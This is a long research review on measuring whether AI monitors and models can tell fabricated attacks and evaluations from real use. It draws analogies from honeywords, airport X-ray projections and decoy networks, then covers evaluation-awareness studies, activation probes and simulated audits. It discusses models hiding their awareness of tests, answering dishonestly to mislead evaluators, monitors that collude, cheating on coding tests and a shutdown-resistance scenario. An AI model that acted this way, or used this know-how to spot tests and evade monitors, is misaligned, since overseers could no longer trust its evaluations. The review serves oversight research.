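Suppose a user's password is a word followed by one digit, and the website makes honeywords by changing the digit, which gives a list of ten passwords from flavors0 to flavors9. If users chose digits evenly, a thief would guess right one time in ten. But Juels and Rivest cite evidence that people who put a one-digit number in a password choose 1 about half the time. A thief who always picks flavors1 is therefore right about half the time, so ε is 0.5 instead of 0.1. The chance of getting into five such accounts without an alarm rises from 1 in 100,000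 to about 3%. The thief can do this even though none of the ten passwords looks fake, because he only needs to know how often people choose each digit.

One remedy Juels and Rivest suggest is for the website to choose the last three digits of every password at random. The real ending is then as random as the false ones, so the list is perfectly flat. This changes the real password to match the fakes, much as Grosse proposed censoring dates in both real and test inputs.

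Because ε is a maximum over all possible thieves, an experiment can show only that it is at least as high as the best attack tried so far. Wang and colleagues attacked four of the methods that Juels and Rivest had proposed, using 104 million leaked passwords:

| Information the attacking program used | Real password picked on the first guess, from a list of 20 |
|---|---|
| None (random guess) | 5% |
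| How popular different passwords are | 29–33% |
| The same, with more advanced statistical models | 34–49% |
| The victim's personal details as well | 57–68% |

The honeyword generation methods stayed the same, and only the discriminator improved. Researchers who stopped after the first attack would have underestimated ε by about half.

According to *Advancing Honeywords for Real-World Authentication Security* (2025), researchers often report such results for one of four levels of attacker. The weakest does not know that honeywords exist, and the strongest knows exactly how the system works and has large password collections and statistical tools. The paper also describes flatness on a scale where 1 means perfectly indistinguishable, so a higher score is better, whereas a higher ε in Juels and Rivest's sense is worse.

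### False weapons in airport X-rays

Many airports use threat image projection, which occasionally inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's baggage. Screeners, the officers who inspect these images, hardly ever see a real threat, and people are more likely to miss things they rarely see. The projections give screeners practice and feedback, and airports measure each screener's performance by the share of projected threats they catch. At many European airports, a screener whose share falls below a minimum has to retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

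Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, studied how often the projections look wrong. They first interviewed nine screeners about the faults they had noticed at work. Then, after an hour's introduction to the possible faults, 51 other screeners rated 600 projections from their own airport on seven-point scales. At least 12 screeners rated each image, and the researchers counted a fault as present if its average rating rounded to five or more.

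In 17% of the images the threat was in an impossible-looking position, for example passing through the heel of a shoe. In 15% it lay at an odd angle to the items around it. The screeners also considered 26% of the scenarios unrealistic, typically because no terrorist would hide a weapon there, as with a gun on top of a small purse. Altogether, 34% of the images had at least one of these problems. Yet when asked about the image in general, the screeners rated only 14% as artificial, perhaps because the specific questions drew their attention to details.

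Position and angle faults affected 7% of the projections onto bags and suitcases, but about 45% of those onto trays of loose items such as shoes and wallets. A threat can plausibly be in more places in a full bag than in a nearly empty tray, because objects in a full bag overlap and an X-ray often does not show which lies on top.

All 600 images were projections and the screeners knew it, so this was not a discriminator test and can't show how often they would have called a genuine threat unrealistic. In the interviews, some said certain weapons looked strangely large, although weapons such as machine guns really are large. Screeners also see so few real bombs that they may not know what colour one should be in an X-ray, and could fail to notice when a projection's colour is wrong.

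In a follow-up, *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), the same researchers had 83 other screeners search the images for threats. They mixed in enough harmless images that only a quarter of the total contained a threat. Threats were easier to find when they were at an odd angle, but not when they were in an impossible position. The researchers suggest that an unusual angle draws attention before the screener has recognised the object, whereas a screener has to find a weapon before noticing that its position is impossible, such as when it passes through a shoe.

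They estimate that without the odd angles, the share of projections that screeners at the airport miss would rise only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Leaving out the simplest baggage images had a far larger effect, lowering the detection rate by about 10 percentage points. These estimates come from correlations, not from an experiment that varied one feature at a time, but they suggest that the projections overstate how well screeners perform mainly because they are easy to find, and only slightly because they look fake. A fabricated attack on a monitor could likewise overstate the monitor's performance if it looks authentic but is clumsier than anything a capable attacker would try.

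### Skilled attackers on decoy networks

Intruders have more at stake than crowd workers or screeners in a study, so their behaviour is valuable evidence, but it is hard to collect. Ayoade, Araujo and colleagues (2020) point out in *Automating Cyberdeception Evaluation with Deep Learning* that studies of intruders need large samples of people with rare skills, raise ethical problems and are very difficult to replicate. They propose testing decoys on automated attacks first and keeping human experts for the final check, since attackers rely heavily on automated tools.

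Bowen and colleagues lured real intruders onto a honeynet, a network of decoy machines. At first they waited for attackers who guess passwords, but these attackers seemed to want only to take over machines for botnets. They then posted working logins on web forums and chat channels, as a careless novice might, and attracted 20 visitors within a week. Almost all soon opened the decoy files, which had names such as "stolen passwords". Five set off an alarm, for example by trying a Gmail login from one of the files. Someone who uses a stolen login presumably believes it is real. The other 15 are harder to interpret, because some may have seen through the decoys and others may just have been curious.

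*Evaluating the Realism of Cyber-Physical Honeynets Against Advanced Attackers* is about honeynets that imitate industrial control systems. The researchers reviewed the literature and found a "critical gap" between published academic methods for detecting honeypots and what attackers do in practice. They also ran a hacking contest and analysed the 8,544 commands it produced to see how participants checked whether a system was real. A discriminator that relies only on the published methods may therefore look for signs that attackers ignore and miss the ones they use.

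### What human studies measure well and badly

The most useful expertise is familiarity with real threats. The screeners knew baggage well but had seen few bombs. The ideal judge of fabricated attacks on AI monitors would have read many real transcripts, including some with genuine attacks, but few people have.

Motivation matters because a real adversary can choose when to act. Suppose a thief has the password lists of 100 accounts, with 20 passwords each, and is certain of the real password in ten of them but can only guess at the other 90. If a study makes the thief answer for every account, the expected score is 10 + 90/20 = 14.5 correct answers out of 100, which looks poor. A thief who is free to pass will try only the ten and never set off an alarm. A study can detect this partial knowledge by asking judges how confident they are and scoring the most confident answers separately. Tsouvalas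 and Nikiforakis paid by the hour. They mention no bonus for accuracy and no easy pair that would have exposed workers who clicked at random, as ELIZA did for Jones and Bergen.

The time allowed changes what a study measures. The screeners in the 2022 study had no reason to hurry and could press a button to put a red frame around the projected threat, so their ratings show which tells people can notice. Those in the follow-up searched 600 images in 60 to 90 minutes, an average of at most nine seconds per image, so their results show which tells affect a search at working speed.

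What judges know about the fakes also matters. Bowen and colleagues' visitors had no warning, whereas the PARALLAX workers knew that any profile might be synthetic. Asking people directly measures how well they can tell fakes from real examples when they try, but not whether they would have become suspicious on their own. Asking directly is the more cautious way to test a monitor that might collude, because such a monitor may well be looking for tests. If the PARALLAX workers had also known that each pair contained exactly one synthetic profile, they would have had only two possible answers, and chance accuracy would have been exactly 50%.

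Researchers often measure agreement between judges with the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when differences between ratings come almost entirely from the images rather than the judges. In the 2022 airport study, the correlation was 0.85 for impossible positions and 0.75 for odd angles, but 0.26 for wrong colours and 0.04 for distorted shapes. Hardly any screeners reported wrong colours or distorted shapes, and when one did, the others usually did not.

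A judge who disagrees with all the others may be mistaken or may have noticed something they missed, and averaging the scores hides the disagreement. If one of 12 judges gives an image a 7 and the rest give it a 1, the average is 1.5 and the image passes. Researchers can check whether that judge noticed something real by testing the judge again on new examples, provided they know the right answers. They can't use agreement among judges in place of those answers, since most of the judges who talked to GPT-4.5 agreed that it was the human.

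Some figures that look like human judgments involve no people. *PHANTOM* (Weinberg, 2026) reports that "human-evaluator acceptance" of fake login credentials rose from 6.2% to 100% when a new method generated them. A formula rated the credentials, and every one above a threshold counted as having fooled a human reviewer. The formula gave higher scores to credentials that contained the organisation's own names, which the new method inserts.

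### People as stand-ins for a machine monitor

People overlook differences that a program finds easily. Hardly anyone reading the 1999 network data would have noticed the time-to-live tell that Mahoney and Chan's one-byte detector exploited. A thief who looks at one list of passwords sees nothing odd, but a program that has counted millions of them can pick out which to try. People's failure to recognise fabricated attacks is therefore weak evidence that a capable monitor would fail too. Human scores can serve as a baseline, as they do in research on whether AI models can spot evaluations, but not as an upper limit on the monitor's performance.

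Success is more informative than failure. If people can name a feature that distinguishes fakes from real attacks, and it still works on examples they haven't seen, a language model that reads the same material could probably use it too.

People can also judge whether an attack makes sense. The list of possible faults that the airport researchers prepared before their interviews covered only how the images looked. Four of the nine screeners added that some threats were in places where no terrorist would put them. A trained classifier could learn to spot this kind of fault only from a good supply of genuine attacks. Security staff who know how intruders work could review fabricated attacks in the same way before anyone uses them to test a monitor.

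## Language models asked whether a single transcript is a test

Many monitors are language models, so a language model is a closer stand-in for a monitor than a person is. In the simplest test, researchers show the model one transcript at a time and ask whether it comes from an evaluation or from real use. They have mostly done this to measure evaluation awareness in models they want to test, so the transcripts are benchmark runs and ordinary sessions, with few attacks, real or fabricated.

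### The first measurements

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well language models can tell whether a transcript is a test. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and questioned nine leading models about them. They started with 28 wordings of the question, kept five that gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 good results at a reasonable cost, and used those five for every model. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gives the study's best AUROC as 0.83 over all the transcripts and 0.95 over the agentic ones, in which a model works through a task with tools.

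An interim report from the same project, *Do models know when they are being evaluated?*, compared models with people. Its three authors rated 198 prompts and transcripts from 0 (obviously designed as an evaluation) to 1 (real use) and treated their average rating as the truth. The answers of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet correlated with these averages at about 0.6 for chats and 0.8 for agentic sessions. But the ratings recorded how real an example looked, so the correlations measure agreement with people rather than accuracy in identifying where the examples came from. The raters often disagreed with one another, while the two models' answers correlated with each other at about 0.9. A commenter on the interim report quotes the later paper as calling the models' evaluation awareness "substantial, though not yet superhuman".

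The authors also looked for the features behind the models' answers. In chats, multiple-choice options were the strongest sign of a test, and typing errors were a sign of real use. In agentic sessions, placeholder file names such as "foo/bar.py" suggested a test, and a user changing the requirements halfway through suggested real use. Formality also came out as strong evidence of real use in agentic sessions, although it had the opposite effect in chats. The agentic result came from the reference sample. The authors had found few real agentic sessions, so they generated some with a coding tool called Aider, and its formal system prompt made those sessions easy to identify.

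Another commenter tried two of the questions on internal coding sessions at Anthropic. When asked whether a session's aim was to help a user or to test the AI, Claude Sonnet 4 called 94 of 100 sessions real on all three attempts. The other six looked as if they might be internal tests. When given the role of an auditor searching for synthetic conversations in the other question, the model raised far more false alarms, even on plainly ordinary work.

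### 746 transcripts and 12 judges

Li and colleagues, from the research programme LASR Labs and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), repeated the measurement with newer models and data. Their collection has 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. The evaluations include software bugs to fix, hacking exercises, science questions and requests for harmful help. The largest source of real sessions is DataClaw, a tool programmers use to publish their sessions with coding agents. Only 13 transcripts come from a set of real sessions in which an agent misbehaved, for example by deleting data or acting without authorisation. These are the closest examples to genuine attacks in the collection, but there are too few for a useful separate score.

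Each judge model first runs the agentic evaluations itself, so that the transcripts show its own behaviour. It then reads each transcript followed by a question, and answers that it is a test or that it is real. The score for a transcript is the share of questions to which the judge answers "test":

P(eval) = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_K) / K,

where K is the number of questions and each v is 1 for "test" and 0 for "real". A transcript that four of five questions identify as a test scores 0.8. Li and colleagues calculated each judge's AUROC from these scores.

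| Developer | Judge | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.76 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.88 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.89 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | 0.78 |
| | GPT-5.1 | 0.80 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 0.83 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot AI, Alibaba | one open model each | 0.78–0.81 |

Newer models did better within each company's range, but the gap of 0.13 between Haiku and Opus partly reflects size, since Haiku is Anthropic's smallest line and Opus is much larger. With this many transcripts, an AUROC near 0.83 has a standard error of about 0.015, so the difference between Sonnet and Opus could easily be due to chance. The newest judges date from March 2026, and if the trend has continued, current models would score higher.

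The mix of chats and agentic sessions also helps the judge a little. Agentic sessions make up 44% of the real transcripts but only 24% of the evaluations. A judge that ranked every chat as more test-like than every agentic session, and ignored everything else, would have an AUROC of 0.60. Scoring the two kinds separately would remove this advantage.

The transcripts labelled as real use include 20 prompts from an Anthropic red-teaming dataset, whose writers attacked a model to find its weaknesses. A judge that calls one of these prompts a test is marked wrong, even though that answer is arguably right.

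Judges can also agree about the facts and still give different answers. In one evaluation, the model has to build a profit-and-loss spreadsheet, and the instructions mention that someone will grade its final message. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated the grading as decisive evidence of a test, while GPT-5.4 answered that real work also involves review and called the task practical. On the benchmark this task comes from, and on one made of real software bugs, GPT-5.4 almost always answered that the motive was to get a practical task done. When asked where the same transcripts came from, it usually answered that they came from a benchmark. Both answers are reasonable for a test made from real work, but only the answer about origin helps identify it as a test.

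Of the 13 evaluations that Li and colleagues compared, simulated audits made with Anthropic's auditing tool Petri were the hardest to recognise. Even these had an average score of about 0.83 across three leading judges, ranging from 0.62 for GPT-5.4 to 0.97 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Choosing questions for each judge

Li and colleagues doubted that questions chosen for GPT-4.1 would suit other models, so they wrote or adapted 20 questions. Seventeen are directly about the purpose or origin of the interaction. The other three are indirect; one, for example, is whether a subtly wrong answer would harm anyone in the real world.

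For each judge, they set aside a fifth of the transcripts, including both tests and real sessions, and both chats and agentic work. They tried all 21,699 combinations of up to five questions on this subset and kept the one with the highest AUROC.

In a check on 250 transcripts, the chosen questions gave an AUROC of 0.91 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.90 for Claude Opus 4.6 on transcripts not used to choose them. GPT-5.4 did about as well with the older set of five questions. Across six judges, choosing questions individually raised the AUROC by 0 to 0.08, with no gain for three of them. The question chosen most often, about who stands to benefit from the interaction, was chosen for five judges but did no better than chance for the sixth, GPT-5.4.

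A developer who tests fabricated attacks with a borrowed question may therefore get a low score because the question is poor, and conclude that the attacks are more realistic than they are. Trying more questions reduces the risk but, as with attacks on honeywords, can't rule out that an untried one would work better.

### The model that wrote the real transcripts

The second correction concerns the reference sample. Public collections contain sessions with many AI models, each with its own way of writing. Li and colleagues tested whether this affects the scores by having six models judge real coding sessions with each of the same six models, using about 50 sessions for each of the 36 combinations of judge and session model.

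Sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.41 on average, compared with 0.53 for OpenAI's models and 0.60 for Google's. All the sessions were real, so a judge that responded only to signs of testing should have scored them about the same. Every judge rated the Claude sessions as the most like real use. Favouritism does not explain this, because judges scored sessions from their own model family only 0.02 lower than sessions from other families.

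In an analysis of variance, the model that wrote the transcript accounts for 11.25% of the variation in scores, the judge for 27.08%, and particular pairings of writer and judge for 3.21%. The remaining 58.47% is variation among transcripts with the same writer and judge.

This can change an AUROC even if the judge and the evaluations stay the same. An evaluation transcript that scores 0.5 ranks above a typical real session with Claude Opus 4.5 and below a typical one with a Google model. The judge therefore appears much better at recognizing evaluations when the reference sample consists of Claude sessions than when it consists of Gemini sessions. Comparisons between judges also become less reliable, because a developer's own model may be tested on a different mix of writers from its rivals.

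The scores might also differ because programmers bring different tasks to different models, rather than because of the models' styles. To separate the two, Li and colleagues reduced each session to the user's first message and a single reply. They kept the original model's reply in one version and had the judge write its own in the other. Replacing the reply cut the share of variance linked to the original model from 2.8% to 1.0%. The order also reversed, as the tasks given to Claude Opus 4.5 looked the most like tests by themselves but the least like tests with its replies. Style therefore seems to be the main cause, but the evidence covers only the opening exchange, where the original model's identity explains far less of the variation than in whole sessions.

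Having the judge's own model rewrite the end of each session did not remove the effect of the writer's identity. When Li and colleagues replaced the last one, three, five or nine messages, identity still explained between 8.4% and 11.3% of the variation, with no steady decline as they replaced more. The earlier messages were still in the original model's words, which presumably gave the judge enough of its style.

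They recommend taking real transcripts from the judge's own model family. A developer testing an unreleased model has no such transcripts, so they also offer a statistical correction:

1. Sort the real transcripts into groups by the family of the model that wrote them and by type, for example Google chats or OpenAI agentic sessions.
2. Express each score as a number of standard deviations above or below its group's average.
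3. Convert that number back into a score, using the average and standard deviation of real transcripts from the judge's own family.
4. Combine 90% of the original score with 10% of the converted one.

Suppose a real Gemini session scores 0.8 in a group with an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2. That score is one standard deviation above average. If real sessions from the judge's own family have an average of 0.4 and the same standard deviation, the converted score is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, and the final score is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.78.

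The weight is only 10% because some groups are too small to give reliable averages. Even so, the adjustment raised the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.07, bringing it closer to the AUROC for real transcripts from the judge's own family alone.

Some of that increase may come from breaking ties rather than from writing style. With at most five yes-or-no questions, a score can take only six values, so many evaluation and real transcripts tie, and AUROC counts each tie as half a success. The correction changes only the real transcripts' scores. In the example, it lowered the session's score from 0.8 to 0.78, so the session now ranks below every evaluation transcript it had tied with. Any downward shift would have turned those ties into successes. A tester could measure this effect by slightly lowering the scores of all real transcripts, whoever wrote them, and seeing how much the AUROC rises.

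The evidence for the chosen weight is also weak. A weight of 5% raised the rank correlation between the judges' corrected order and their order on own-family transcripts from 0.83 to 0.89, and higher weights added little. With six judges, that improvement amounts to putting one neighbouring pair in the right order.

Even before any correction, a discriminator can separate fabricated attacks from genuine transcripts by style alone if one model wrote all the attacks and others wrote the genuine transcripts. The tester can avoid this by using the same model for both, or at least measure the effect by running the test on genuine transcripts from different models.

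### Priming and honest answers

Asking a judge whether a transcript is a test suggests that it might be one, an effect called priming. A judge that would not otherwise have considered the possibility may then treat every transcript as suspect, including those from real sessions.

Li and colleagues report AUROC mainly for this reason. In the earlier example of eight transcripts, the fabricated ones scored 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 and the genuine ones 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. If priming raises every score by 0.1, the order doesn't change, so the AUROC stays at 0.81. But a fixed cut-off of 0.5 might now flag transcripts that had scored below it.

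Priming does change the AUROC if it affects some transcripts more than others. If the question raises only the ambiguous genuine transcript's score, from 0.4 to 0.65, that transcript scores higher than the fabricated one at 0.6. The judge then ranks 12 of the 16 pairs correctly instead of 13, and the AUROC falls to 0.75. Strong priming also creates ties when scores are made from yes-or-no answers, because those scores can't exceed 1 and priming pushes both genuine and fabricated transcripts up to that maximum.

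Measuring this distortion would require a question that neither mentions nor implies testing. The indirect questions come closer, but asking whether the user already knows what a good answer looks like still raises suspicion.

The method also relies on honest answers. Li and colleagues treat a prompted score as an upper bound on what the model would detect unprompted, because a model that can't tell tests from real use when asked is unlikely to do so by itself. This fails if the model can tell them apart but deliberately answers wrongly, which they say neither their study nor earlier ones tested. A model that aimed to make evaluators trust their tests would have a reason to answer this way. High scores don't depend on honesty, because a model can't reliably pick out the tests without some ability to recognise them.

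### Reading recognition from activations

Researchers with access to a model's internals can look there for signs that it recognizes a test, instead of asking it. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. They trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations.

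Their most useful probe came from very simple examples. Each asked the model whether it was aware of being in an evaluation, and ended with a ready-made answer, "yes" in one copy and "no" in the other. The researchers recorded the activations at the answer, averaged them over each kind, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction v in the space of activations. To score a new text of T tokens (the words and pieces of words that the model processes), they computed

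s = (1/T) · Σ aₜ · v,

where aₜ is the model's activation at token t. A high score means that the activations point, on average, towards "yes".

They made such probes from six sets of examples at each of the model's 80 layers, 480 probes in total, and used short prompts from an earlier benchmark to pick the best layer for each set. On these prompts the simple probe had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.517 for a random direction, 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for the number of special characters. The probe's score is slightly inflated because they chose its layer using the same prompts.

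The researchers then applied the probe to four datasets that others had made to study deception. It classified as test-like 37% of the prompts in one, 81% in another, 94% in the third and all of the prompts in the last, which is about insider trading. Some of the datasets contained conversations scripted by a model instructed to act deceptively or honestly, and the deceptive versions tended to look more like tests than the honest ones. Fabricated attacks may have the same problem, but the comparison included no genuine deception, which might also have looked more like a test.

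This method avoids both problems with asking. Nothing in the text suggests a test during measurement, and the model has no answer to falsify. It also works on models of very different sizes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports AUROCs above 0.7 at the best layer in all six models it examined. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, tested 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters and found that the signal followed a power law in model size. Outsiders can't use probes on closed models such as Claude or GPT, but a developer can use them on its own monitor.

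However, a probe may be detecting the format of a prompt rather than the model's recognition of a test. Benchmarks tend to have a standard layout, with numbered options or set headings, that real users seldom copy. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* compared benchmark and real prompts while partly controlling for layout and genre. The probes responded overwhelmingly to the structured format of benchmarks and failed to generalise to free-form prompts. Similarly, Nguyen and colleagues had found that their probe misclassified real users' mathematics questions as tests when they resembled benchmark questions.

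A monitor could still use layout to recognise badly made attacks. But a low score from a probe that relies only on layout could mislead a developer. An attack edited into a real coding session keeps that session's layout, so the probe would give it a low score even if the monitor could recognise the attack in other ways.

A probe also can't show that the model uses what the probe finds. Nguyen and colleagues instructed the model to do badly on a test of hazardous knowledge, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Pushing its activations along the probe's direction as it answered restored less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while adding a sentence to the prompt about being in real use restored 83%. Perhaps the model doesn't use that direction. But it was doing badly because it had been told to, not because it had recognised a test, so the direction may have been irrelevant to this task.

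### What models notice without being asked

A monitor at work receives instructions to look for harm, not for tests, but current models often think of testing by themselves.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) is based on pre-release tests of models. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of the runs in one such test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

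The 96% figure can't be compared with an AUROC because it comes only from tests, and an AUROC also depends on scores on real sessions. If the model raised the possibility of a test in 96% of real sessions too, raising it wouldn't help distinguish tests from real sessions. Considering that a session might be a test is also weaker than concluding that it is one.

Models can also recognise tests without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research organisation IAPS, cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified 80% of evaluations but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified fewer evaluations (72%) but disclosed its awareness more often (11%). *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that most of the open models it placed in staged scenarios almost never said they were being tested. Counting such remarks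 in transcripts therefore gives only a minimum for how often models recognise tests, and the count can fall even as recognition rises.

Anthropic also tries to measure a model's unspoken awareness that it is being tested. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states examines each transcript from the company's simulated audits, and a second model rates the evidence from 1 to 10. A rating of 6 or more means that the audited model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached that level for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that the wording of Anthropic's report leaves the true prevalence unclear, and that the report hardly estimates how much, or in which direction, awareness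 changes the model's behaviour.

The unprompted test of a monitor would give it its ordinary instructions and a mixture of fabricated and genuine attacks. The developer would compare how often the monitor's reasoning, or a probe on its activations, suggested that it suspected a test in each group. The developer would also need to compare the monitor's verdicts on fabricated and genuine attacks of similar difficulty, since a monitor can suspect a test and still judge every transcript on its merits.

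## Simulated audits compared in pairs with real sessions

A model that rates transcripts one at a time needs a threshold for calling one a test, and some models' thresholds are so low that they label ordinary coding sessions as tests. Showing the model a simulated session next to a real one removes the need for a threshold, because the model only has to pick the one that looks more real. Researchers at AISI used such pairs to check their simulated audits, and Kissane and colleagues turned the choices into a score called the realism win rate.

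### The judge's task

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk et al., 2026) tested whether models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants at an AI company. The researchers staged the scenarios with Petri and took real sessions from AISI staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A judge saw two sessions in random order, gave a short explanation, and said which was more likely to come from an evaluation. The researchers worded the question eight ways so that the result would not depend on any single wording.

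Kissane and colleagues use a single prompt wording, which tells the judge that one transcript comes from a synthetic test of the assistant and the other from a real user, and asks for a ranking from least to most realistic. Their main judge is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reasons before it answers. They compare each audit with every transcript in the reference sample, so an audit ranked as more realistic in 8 of 25 pairs scores 32%.

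One reference sample consists of 25 Claude Code sessions by the first author. The other has 30 transcripts, of which 10 are Claude Code sessions and 20 come from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. In ten of the WildChat conversations the user asks for something harmful, and in the other ten the user is in an unusual or vulnerable situation.

### Real prompts, tools and code

The main experiment used audits that check whether a model cheats at programming. In each of five scenarios, the auditor asks the target to fix code that fails a test and tells it not to change the test. Part of the test is impossible to satisfy, so the target can either cheat, for instance by rewriting the test, or admit that it can't pass the test. The researchers ran each scenario ten times under each condition, with Sonnet 4.5 as both auditor and target.

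By default, the auditor invents the whole setting. Kissane and colleagues gave it a library of real system prompts (the standing instructions that a company gives a model), tool definitions and codebases, with an index and tools for copying files into the audit. For the scenario about plotting software, the library included a real bug from the Matplotlib plotting package. With the library, the average win rate against the Claude Code sessions rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, so the judge still identified the audit in about two-thirds of pairs. Each average covers 1,250 comparisons, with each of 50 audits paired with each of 25 real sessions.

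The library suited these scenarios unusually well. When the codebases were less relevant, the win rate was slightly lower, and the auditor more often ignored the library and made up its own code. Both weaker and stronger auditors produced more realistic audits with the library than without it.

The judge's reasoning shows which signs of fabrication the library removed. Without the library, the judge often called the audit "too clean". That complaint and those about unrealistic users and artificial pressure became much rarer when the auditor had the library. Complaints about inconsistent tool results became slightly more common, probably because the auditor still had to make up those results and had more trouble keeping track of a large real codebase than a small invented one.

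The more realistic audits did not significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated. With 50 audits per condition, the experiment could easily have missed a change of 10 or 15 percentage points, unless the rate was close to 0% or 100%. An older model, Sonnet 3.7, cheated slightly more in the realistic audits, but the error bars were large. Kissane and colleagues also suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain whether it is being tested, and with a win rate of 33%, it could still be almost certain in many audits. Evidence from other studies is mixed. According to *improving audit realism with inference time compute*, Claude models misbehave more when researchers reduce their awareness of being tested, while in some other models lower awareness goes with less concerning behaviour.

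### Tells in the environment and tells in the task

Souly and colleagues separate two kinds of clues that might lead a model to recognise a test. The first kind is in the environment, such as a suspiciously convenient tool or a user whose messages don't read like a real user's. The second is in the task itself. An assistant that suddenly has the chance to sabotage its own successor may reasonably suspect a test even when every file and message is authentic.

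To test the simulated environment separately from the scenarios, the researchers had a language model summarise the tasks in the real AISI sessions, then ran the same tasks in simulation. They had rebuilt Claude Code's system prompt and tools by studying the requests it sends. The best judge, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, picked out the simulated session only 62% of the time, and most of the others did worse than chance. But the judges could still tell that the sabotage scenarios were simulated, even though these used the same environment. In their reasoning, they often mentioned that these situations were more sensitive and had higher stakes than the real sessions.

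Differences in writing style may have confounded the comparison of ordinary tasks. The real sessions all came from Sonnet 4.5, while the simulated sessions each judge read came from its own model. Li and colleagues later found that the model that wrote a real transcript can strongly affect how much it looks like a test. This effect could have pushed some judges' scores below 50%.

Kissane and colleagues had the same problem with a scenario about shutdown. The target, Claude Sonnet 4, works through a queue of small programming tasks until it receives an alert that a new model will replace it and that all progress will be lost. It can edit the script that will shut it down. Even with the library of real resources, the win rate against the mixed reference sample was near 0%.

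They then rewrote the story so that the target builds a machine-learning system over many steps, and the alert appears at the end of an ordinary tool result once the work is well under way. The win rate rose to 15.0% without the library and 19.3% with it. Real prompts and code had added 28 points in the cheating scenarios but added only four here, because the judge's main objection was to the situation itself.

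A companion study of chat audits, *tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little*, found a similar limit. The study gave the auditor a tool that wrote more human-sounding user messages. This raised the win rate from 23% to 47% when the judge saw only the opening message, but brought no improvement when the judge saw the whole audit. Complaints about unrealistic user behaviour fell from 21% of transcripts to 7%, but the judge still cited the harmful subject and how neatly the conversation built up to it. One judge noted that people in a real mental health crisis rarely follow such a tidy storyline.

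Stronger judges have since made signs of simulation in the environment a problem again, even in ordinary tasks. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) took the opening messages of 50 real Claude Code sessions and had the auditor simulate the rest. Each judge compared the 50 simulations in which it had been the target with all 50 real sessions. The win rate for standard Petri audits was 47% with Claude Haiku 4.5, 31% with Sonnet 4.6, 22% with Opus 4.7 and 14% with Opus 4.8. The near-chance results from AISI therefore apply to that simulation and the judges of 2025, and a developer can't assume that they hold for a newer monitor.

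### Real conversations that look like tests

When Kissane and colleagues paired real transcripts with one another, Sonnet 4.5 rated the harmful conversations as less realistic than the coding sessions, with conversations involving vulnerable users in between. Google's Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias, so the bias depends partly on the model.

As a control, the companion study checked what the judge cited when it mistook a real conversation for the simulated one. It often cited harmful content, but rarely an overly neat storyline or unrealistic user behaviour. The latter two are therefore useful signs of a simulation, while harmful content is misleading because it arouses suspicion in real conversations too.

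The models seem to rarely mention suspecting a test until somebody asks. When Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 answered the opening messages of real harmful conversations, they said they might be in a test only about 1% of the time.

This bias matters for fabricated attacks, which are harmful by design. Suppose they win only 10% of pairs against ordinary coding sessions. If genuine attacks also win 10%, the low score reflects the judge's reaction to harm and is no evidence of a flaw in the fabrication. If genuine attacks win 40%, something about the fabricated ones gives them away. Equal scores would not prove that the two are indistinguishable, since the judge might mark them down for different reasons. Pairing fabricated attacks directly with genuine ones avoids the problem, if the tester has enough genuine ones.

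A monitor that takes every attack for a test, whether real or fabricated, is also less dangerous than it sounds, because its suspicion doesn't help it choose which attacks to let through. Souly and colleagues similarly argue that if tests and real use contained the same mix of tasks, targets would become suspicious because of the task equally often in both, and the tests would still represent real use fairly well. That mix is hard to match because testers are most interested in catastrophic attacks that have hardly ever happened.

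The harmful WildChat conversations are only a rough stand-in for genuine attacks. In them a person asks a chatbot for something harmful, whereas in an attack by an AI agent the harm is in what the agent does, often after an innocent request. A judge might find such an attack more or less suspicious than a WildChat conversation.

### Pairs, single ratings and stated awareness

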